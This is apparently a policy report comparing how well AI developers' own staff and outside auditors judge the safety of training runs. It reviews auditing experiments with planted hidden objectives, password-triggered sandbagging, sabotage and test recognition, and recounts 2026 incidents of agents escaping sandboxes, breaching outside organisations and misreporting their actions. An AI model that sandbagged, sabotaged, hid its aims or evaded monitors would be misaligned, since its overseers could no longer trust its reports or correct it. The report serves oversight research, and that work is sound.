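Moore and colleagues then tested whether people can set a role aside. They put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company that was for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. Agents earned a $3 bonus if their private estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation made by a panel of eight professors. They had nothing to gain by favouring their clients at this stage, but the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

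The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated the effect. On average, the sellers' agents thought their role had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

Agents received a flat fee, a share of the client's result or the hope of future business from the client, and the type of pay made no detectable difference to their private valuations. This suggests that removing staff's financial stake in a training run might leave much of their bias in place. But the sums were a few dollars and each pay group had only about 19 agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether shares worth millions would affect judgment. A further experiment with 112 new volunteers, in which every agent received a flat fee, found a smaller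 gap between the two sides, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. This was a useful repetition, but the same team ran it.

In the earlier formula, an insider's loss is w + b², the variance of the error plus the square of the bias. If the professors' figure is right, the sellers' agents in the two-agent experiment with varied pay had a bias of $3.6 million, so b² is about 13. Their valuations varied widely, and w is about 55. Random error therefore added roughly four times as much to their loss as bias did. For the buyers' agents, w is about 26 and b² about 17. The volunteers were not valuation experts. Experts' valuations would probably vary less, which would make bias a larger share of their total error.

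The two groups' biases also nearly cancelled out. The midpoint of their average valuations was $13.7 million in the first experiment and $13.9 million in the repeat, both close to the professors' figure. This gives some support to OpenAI's planned dissent reports, as long as the dissenter is really free to argue the other side. The results also suggest that an outside reviewer hired to look for danger may overstate it as much as the developer's staff understate it.

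### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied auditors whose livelihoods were at stake. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. An AI company that chose and paid its evaluators would create the same incentive. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would usually cost, which suggests that auditors often did not take all the required samples. When independent engineers measured the same plants again, 59% exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the auditors had reported only 7% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

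The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new audit system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

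Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the new one, which rules out that it simply attracted more honest firms. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, although the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reform did not end false reporting, as 39% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

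The researchers randomized the package as a whole, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of its parts, though the paper includes some weaker evidence about them.

| Part of the package | What it changed for the auditor | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant could no longer choose or dismiss its auditor | None |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant, and it covered the typical cost of the work | None, and extra income alone cannot explain the change, because the same firms reported differently under the two systems |
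| Repeat measurements | A false reading had a one-in-five chance of a check | Tentative: firms that had recently faced a check also reported more accurately at plants outside the scheme |
| Pay for accuracy | Accurate reports earned more | Moderate: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomize its timing |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat audit reform depend on one another. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor profits from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional repeat measurements. Without those measurements, a plant can secretly pay its auditor on top of the official fee. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund is therefore reasonable, but the Gujarat results do not show that it would work without repeat measurements.

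### Misjudgment without a motive

Experts can also be badly wrong when they gain nothing from the error. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the programmers forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred the tools.

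In one experiment, programmers working on their own projects expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the researchers allowed AI. The programmers were much better at judging the work itself, and their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. Staff who understand their current model may likewise misjudge how a new training method will change its successor.

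The researchers also asked 54 machine-learning experts, some from frontier AI companies, to predict the result. These experts received a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for accuracy, yet on average they predicted that AI would cut working time by 38%. Of all the people in these experiments, they most resemble a developer's staff. Their error is evidence of overconfidence in AI tools, but the study did not test whether working for an AI company made their overconfidence worse.

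The slowdown may already be out of date. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. Ten programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many enthusiastic AI users refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

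The follow-up weakens the claim that AI slows programmers down, but it does not show whether they now judge their own speed correctly. In a survey, METR (2026) says it knows of no study besides the original trial that compares people's estimates with a field measurement of the same group. The evidence that programmers misjudge their speed therefore comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025.

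In the survey, 349 technical workers, including programmers and academics, reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and about three times as fast. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted for it, though they may also have overcorrected or do different kinds of work. The survey may not be representative, since only about 2% of people contacted by email replied. Still, the results are weak evidence that showing experts their past errors can make them more cautious.

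AI companies use similar self-reports to judge how much their models speed up research. According to METR, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of two recent Claude models and 130 for a later one, Mythos. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on workers' judgments of themselves.

### Bias, dishonesty and disclosure

Self-interest can lead experts to misreport what they know, or it can distort their beliefs so that they sincerely report something wrong. The Gujarat auditors were often dishonest, since many probably submitted readings they had never taken. The agents in the company-sale experiments seem to have believed their own valuations. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process behind such bias moral seduction and use it to explain why professionals often do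 not realise how far a conflict has compromised them. Ethical Systems' research summary *Conflicts of Interest* similarly attributes much of the harm from such conflicts to unintentional bias, which affects well-meaning professionals too.

Fines, bonuses and the risk of a check give a dishonest expert reasons to tell the truth, but they have less effect on a biased expert, who already believes the report is true. The $3 bonus for accuracy did not remove the agents' bias, although larger rewards might have made them think harder. An independent measurement can expose either problem without anyone having to prove a motive.

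People in the experiments were poor judges of how much their roles had affected them, so an insider's sincere denial of such influence is weak evidence. Holden Karnofsky may still be right that pressure to declare Anthropic's models safe did not lead the company to make unreasonable calls.

A common remedy is to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a reviewer's shareholdings. Readers then know which way to suspect a bias, and can discount the advice or look for a second opinion. But they cannot learn how large the bias is from an expert who does not know. Suppose a buyer's agent in the company-sale experiment had disclosed that the valuation was $0.13 million too low, the average self-estimate of bias. A reader who added that amount to the average valuation would still have been about $4 million below the professors' figure. Agents on a flat fee would have had no financial interest to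 declare, yet their valuations were biased too. Cain also stresses disclosure's many shortcomings in a dissertation on the subject.

Conflicts of interest can bias experts' opinions of the rules meant to control those conflicts. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias when they judged conflict-of-interest rules for their own field. Frontier developers write most of their own safety frameworks, so the same bias could affect a framework before anyone applies it to a particular training run.

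### What carries over to training runs

None of these experiments involved approving an AI training run or randomly varied the interests of AI staff or evaluators. The company-sale experiments involved strangers who spent a short time in an invented role. Developers' staff have far more at stake, which could make their bias larger. It could also be smaller, because they work in teams, know far more about the subject than the volunteers did, and would themselves suffer from a serious accident. The experiments are better evidence that bias exists, and that the people affected underestimate it, than of its size in an AI company.

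The Gujarat remedy applies best where an outsider can repeat a measurement. An independent tester could rerun a random sample of a developer's safety tests on the same checkpoint, with the same tools and prompts. Nobody can measure a successor model before it exists, but staff can record their predictions before a run and compare them with the test results. Such a record would show how far the developer's judgment tends to err on questions that tests can answer. It would be much less informative about rare disasters, because a run that ends safely does not prove that the risk was low.

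## Experiments on how much access an outside auditor needs

The engineers who checked Gujarat's auditors only had to measure the same plants again, but an outsider checking a developer's claims about a model can examine only what the developer allows. In the earlier formula, v − w < b², better access should lower v, the variance of the outsider's error. Researchers have tried to find out by how much. In many of their experiments, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

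### Kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added two of their own.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any input the auditor chooses | Standard tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
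| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy its weights | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | The weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes an input) and the ability to train the model further | Study of the model's internal workings, and further training that brings out dormant abilities |
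| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Checks on the developer's methods, and tests aimed at what those methods missed |

Casper and colleagues argue that audits with only black-box access are unreliable at finding failures that standard tests miss, because the auditor has to guess which of a vast number of possible inputs matter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. De facto white-box access addresses part of the companies' objection to giving auditors more access, because the auditor can examine the weights without being able to copy them.

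Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor must have. They say it gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's design, and carries less risk for the developer than deeper access. They also say its results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

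Time and background information also matter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines them with model access into three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a sudden jump in abilities or a deployment decision that depends on the evaluation. Approving a successor run based on test results is much closer to the cases for the highest level. In practice, Charnock and colleagues note, two outside bodies had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

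### Trading access against data and computing power

If a developer refuses deeper access, an auditor might make up for it with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far this works in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied each probe's access to the target model, number of queries and size, with 64 runs for each combination. Probes with access to the model's internals started with the layer of activations nearest the output and worked back towards the input.

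One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. Here more queries and larger probes each cut the error by up to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the estimate is a difference between average outputs, and a black-box auditor can already see the outputs.

The next task was to catch a developer who secretly returns the model's response to a different question from the one the auditor asked. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by their chance of ranking a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had, so extra data could not replace access. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output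 added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Of the three tasks, this one bears most directly on whether an outsider can check a developer they do not trust.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Seeing one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with no internal access and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. A probe with one layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

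But these probes had learned from lies that the models told on instruction. When Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind of lie the score was close to chance, and on some kinds more access lowered it. An auditor of a new frontier model will not have labelled examples of the deceptions they most worry about, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the probes would work.

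The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five input numbers, not language models, and some of the published charts show only the best of the 64 runs, which overstates how well the probes usually performed. Goyal and colleagues also did not test access to weights or training data. Their results support negotiating access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit, but do not show what combination would be enough for a frontier training run.

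### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks reported the best-known blind experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. For example, the model might make an irrelevant film recommendation because it had learned that reward models favour them. Four human teams then investigated the model.

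Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the one team that could only query the model failed. This is evidence that deep access helps, but only one team worked without it, and its failure might have had as much to do with its members or luck. The experiment also doesn't show how much the weights helped compared with the training data. The training data included invented documents describing the reward models' flaws, so a team that could search the data could read about the flaws the model was exploiting. A flaw that developed by accident might leave no such description.

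Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Two black-box methods had sometimes revealed something about the original model's flaws. Asking it to write the user's next message did so in 1.2% of samples, and having it describe the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the copy, which had also learned to resist interrogation. The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the flaws, but they ran no blind test, so they do not know whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

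Human auditors cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the game to an AI agent instead. Under standard settings, the agent solved it 13% of the time.

### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities, threatens approval decisions more directly, because developers' safety policies depend on tests for dangerous abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to say which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could on some tests unless the input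 contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

In its first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models and declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the answers of a real, much smaller model, so Cedar's mistakes looked honest. A probe for deception gave some correct warnings, but the double negatives also triggered it, and the blue team did not trust it enough to rely on it.

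The blue team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Training Cedar on a single worked example restored its full performance and raised the team's estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But the team ran out of time before trying this on the one test where Oak was underperforming. It also dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak, and finished with correct verdicts on two of the five models. Taylor and colleagues later found that with more time the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared one of the harmless models. A few more days might have helped the team as much as permission to train did.

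That harmless model, Yew, shows how outside-the-box access can help an auditor. The red team made Yew by copying the small model that the blue team was using as a trusted reference, then adding layers that did nothing, so that it looked bigger than it was. The blue team thought it 95% likely that Yew was hiding its abilities. Anyone with the training records would have known at once that it wasn't, but the rules forbade the blue team to work out where the models came from. An insider's knowledge of a model's history could have settled a question that 240 hours of testing did not, and a developer could share such knowledge in a document.

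The study had one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate. Its results suggest that undoing sandbagging is easier than proving it. Training on one correct example always recovered the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement was not reliable proof of sandbagging. A reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, since they can use the model's score after this training. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use the method for now, but warn that models might resist it if they sandbagged for their own reasons rather than because of a planted password.

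### AI agents as auditors

Access is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know how to use it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AuditBench* with AI auditors, which can repeat a test thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which made 56 models. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

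The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface. Tools for reading or altering activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained more strongly against confessing. The agent did best, succeeding in 58.0% of runs, with a tool that used no internal access. In this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat the plain chat interface by more than about two percentage points.

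This seems to contradict the 2025 game, in which the team without internal access failed, partly because the agent used its tools badly. The agent never called the plain-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the second model's help. In other runs, internal tools produced evidence of the planted behaviour, but the agent did not draw the right conclusion. The black-box tools in *AuditBench* also required control over the raw format of the model's input, which ordinary users of a chat service do not have. An agreement promising an auditor "black-box access" could therefore mean anything from the 35.5% version to the 58% version.

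Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a human and an AI auditor working together. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and placed them among two harmless versions. The AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

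Bowman classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's own report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them, many of which contained other strange behaviour. Bowman found the missing evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

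The result somewhat favours insiders. The saboteur models sabotaged mainly Anthropic's own work, and the researchers had trained them on records of real internal use. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that such models would be hard to tell from harmless ones without relevant data, which an outsider would have only if the company shared it. But some sabotage had spread to ordinary programming tasks, where an outsider with good tools might have found it. None of these experiments had a developer's staff and outside auditors examine the same model, so they do not directly measure the gap between the two groups.

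### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that somebody is testing it. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which frontier models recognised tests and behaved differently in them. A test is meant to sample how the model behaves in use. If the model can tell the two apart, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

An example came up by chance in Anthropic's experiment, when one of the saboteurs received an improper request to release another model, backed by a false claim of emergency authority. Its private reasoning covered whether the situation was real or a test, and how good behaviour in a test might earn it more freedom to do damage later. It then checked the claim, found it false and refused, so an auditor who saw only its actions would have judged the response exemplary.

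The problem is worse for outsiders because they usually have to invent their test scenarios, and an invented company with invented files may look artificial. Insiders can build tests from real work and watch the model while it does that work, as OpenAI's staff did with their long-running model. A developer could narrow this gap by giving outsiders records of internal use, including the model's reasoning where available.

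A model that recognises an audit may behave well during it, which weakens a clean result for insiders as well as outside auditors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that an audit catches nine out of ten such models and never wrongly flags a safe one. After a clean audit, the chance falls to about 1%. If four out of five of the dangerous models would recognise the audit and behave well, the audit catches only 18% of them, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Neither the developer's staff nor an outside auditor would know from the clean result which case they were in. An alignment assessment, which tests for harmful aims or tendencies, is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody can show that the model did not recognise it as a test. A bad result is still informative, because a model has little reason to fake misconduct.

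### What planted flaws can show

Researchers plant flaws so that they know the right answer when they mark the auditors' work. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges gradually over a long training run may be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some of their saboteurs' confessions were by-products of the training method.

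Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Taylor's red team tried to defeat the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. A model that began to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its reasoning, though Taylor and colleagues accept that it could be either easier or harder to catch. Finding a planted flaw therefore doesn't guarantee that auditors would find natural ones. Failure is more worrying when the planted flaw is simple, because an audit that misses it gives little reason to expect it would find subtler ones.

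The auditors in these experiments also knew more than they would in reality. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether there was anything to find, and it was not penalised for wrong guesses. When Taylor and colleagues included harmless models, the blue team's most common mistake was a false alarm, which in a real approval decision would have held up a safe run.

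All of these auditors examined a finished model. A reviewer deciding whether reinforcement learning may continue can examine a checkpoint in the same way. Before pre-training begins, an outside reviewer has only outside-the-box access, which the experiments have tested least.

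## The developers' record in judging their own models and runs

The most direct evidence of how insiders judge dangerous models comes from real decisions they made when delay was expensive. This evidence is biased because the companies choose which decisions to announce. Most of the public cases from 2026 involve OpenAI, which has published the most about its procedures and whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

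### Decisions that cost the company something

OpenAI's staff identified the faults in their long-running model from its recorded actions and reasoning. Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that tracks a whole session and can interrupt it.

To check the repair, OpenAI's staff replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no percentages, and it acknowledged that a replayed session may not reproduce the original misconduct. A reviewer who graded the model on what it attempted might have called two of the missed cases serious. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In the other, it issued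 a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

OpenAI gave no dates for the discovery or the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how fast the staff acted. It published the account on 20 July, several weeks after access was restored.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August is better documented. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and paused parts of its development. This may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The evidence came from the company's own evaluations. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but staff worried that some of them had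 appeared in its training data. They built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

This careful work led to a conclusion that cost the company money. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research, and it estimated that the expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. A Critical rating also benefits a company by advertising its model's power to investors and customers, but a company that wanted only publicity could have claimed the ability without pausing anything.

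OpenAI's August pause, the most widely reported of the summer, stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". That category did not include the model that drove the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI traced the attack to an internal research model from a series of RL runs that began in May and June, none of which it intended for public release. Its July restrictions on research clusters did cover models of that kind.

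GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. OpenAI's researchers found in internal tests that the model did not always report its actions accurately and that it went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch shortly before its annual developer conference. The model was also better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*), so the staff turned down something customers would have wanted. Neither article gives test scores or the date the researchers found the problem.

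This decision is good evidence about OpenAI's standards for release, but weaker evidence about its judgment in approving training runs, because the staff made the decision after training had produced the fault. On 1 September, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Within four weeks, the staff reported that Astra's planned update was worse at staying within its authority. Good results on one model had given them little warning about the next, yet such results are most of the evidence anyone has when deciding whether to start a successor run.

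### Problems that staff noticed late

The long-running model also weakens the case for relying on insiders, because their own tests had cleared it for internal use. OpenAI says that evaluations designed for shorter-running models can miss such behaviour, and concludes that developers must combine testing with closely monitored use. That is reasonable, but it means that a sound decision to admit a model depends on good monitoring afterwards.

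In July the monitoring had large gaps. On 20 July, the day it published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives this date.

According to OpenAI's retrospective tests, the safeguards it was then using for its commercial products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. When it replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes. Both results probably overstate how well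 the safeguards would have worked, since the engineers knew by then what kind of attack to look for. Even so, much of the failure seems to have come from where the company put its monitors. Its staff concentrated on the workloads they had judged riskiest, a judgment insiders are supposed to be best at, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an evaluation outside those workloads.

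Another intrusion seems to have become public about three months after it happened. In June 2026, OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to a state complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At the end of September, Rai described an OpenAI model's entry into an Australian health database as a recent embarrassment for the company. The three-month estimate assumes these are the same intrusion, which seems likely.

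Anthropic's record has a similar gap. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the announcement to the end of July and the misconfigured evaluations back to April. Either Anthropic's staff failed to notice the breaches for up to three months, or they noticed some of them and said nothing. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, though neither article establishes this.

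Detection has improved since then. When a model in training reached the internet through a DNS misconfiguration on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company has also searched its past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Only a body with access to the logs could have done this search, which supports the claim that insiders are indispensable, but the results also show how much insiders had missed the first time.

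### Restarting OpenAI's largest run

On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run until smaller-scale work had produced "more evidence of alignment". Forkast reports that Mia Glaese, who leads its alignment work, said around then that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal". The run restarted ten days later.

OpenAI explained the restart in two sentences of a post on 1 September. It had held back its larger runs while it raised its safety and security standards for the training environment, and it restarted the largest once the new requirements were in place. In the same post, it listed improvements it had made during the earlier two-week pause, including isolation and network controls, wider monitoring, and stricter alignment training and thresholds. It did not publish the alignment threshold or the results of the smaller runs meant to inform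 the decision. The alignment results it published were for Astra, but the run it had held back was for a later version.

OpenAI's emphasis also shifted between the two statements, from evidence about the model in August to the environment around it in September. A well-sealed environment limits the damage a misaligned model can do, but it doesn't show whether the model is misaligned. OpenAI may have had good evidence about both the model and its environment, but nobody outside the company can check whether it met its own test.

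OpenAI did not name the people who approved the restart or mention any outside review. The approval procedure in its Preparedness Framework deals mainly with deployment, and OpenAI did not say whether it followed that procedure here. The run restarted four days before the company formally rated Astra as Critical and a month before it published its procedure for safety cases, so staff were working without rules they would soon consider necessary.

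In November, OpenAI agreed that METR, an outside evaluator, would assess the alignment and monitoring of its largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If this is the run that restarted in August, METR's work will begin almost three months into it.

OpenAI had said it designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself open a path to the internet. Twenty-three days after the restart, the DNS misconfiguration opened such a path. Business Today does not say whether the model responsible belonged to the restarted run or was working under the new controls. Either way, OpenAI had resumed large-scale training while some of its research systems still had the kind of hole it had been trying to close.

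OpenAI published much more about its next restart, on 1 October. During the 11-day pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own configuration, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Staff repaired the flaws before training resumed. OpenAI had also attacked its own environments during the August pause, so either those tests missed the weaknesses or the systems had changed since. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This wording leaves open the possibility of a route that is harder to exploit.

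OpenAI's October decision to resume training therefore rested on a test designed to prove the company wrong, and the test did find faults. But the company's own staff designed the test, made the repairs and judged the result. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had reported weaknesses in the company's internal systems from a separate pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

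### How Anthropic judges its threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so it no longer has to stop if a model crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards.

The change affects how staff judge a model as well as what follows from their judgment. When a finding of danger could stop the company's work, staff had a strong reason to find that a model was not dangerous, the pressure Karnofsky described. A finding with weaker consequences is easier to make honestly, but it also protects the public less. Anthropic has since put off pre-training for six weeks without being bound to, but it chose the moment and could have ended the delay whenever it liked. The pledge was meant for harder cases, in which a rival is close behind and Anthropic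 could lose its place at the frontier by waiting.

The best-documented threshold judgment concerns Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model was not able, or very close to being able, to fully automate research in key fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was therefore very low. The model had scored at the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of independent work, so the company could no longer use those tests to rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, and the central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

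At first, five of the 16 chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

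METR had more serious objections to the survey itself. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have had a unanimous result in favour of safety. For a severe risk, the difference between 40% and 1% is critical. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any number.

The questionnaire's wording and the follow-up also leaned towards reassurance. Anthropic introduced the questionnaire to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and put the central question in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see". It then went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the count of higher-risk answers but not raise it. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, and some might have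 raised their estimates on reflection. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, so the problem is more likely a biased procedure than dishonesty.

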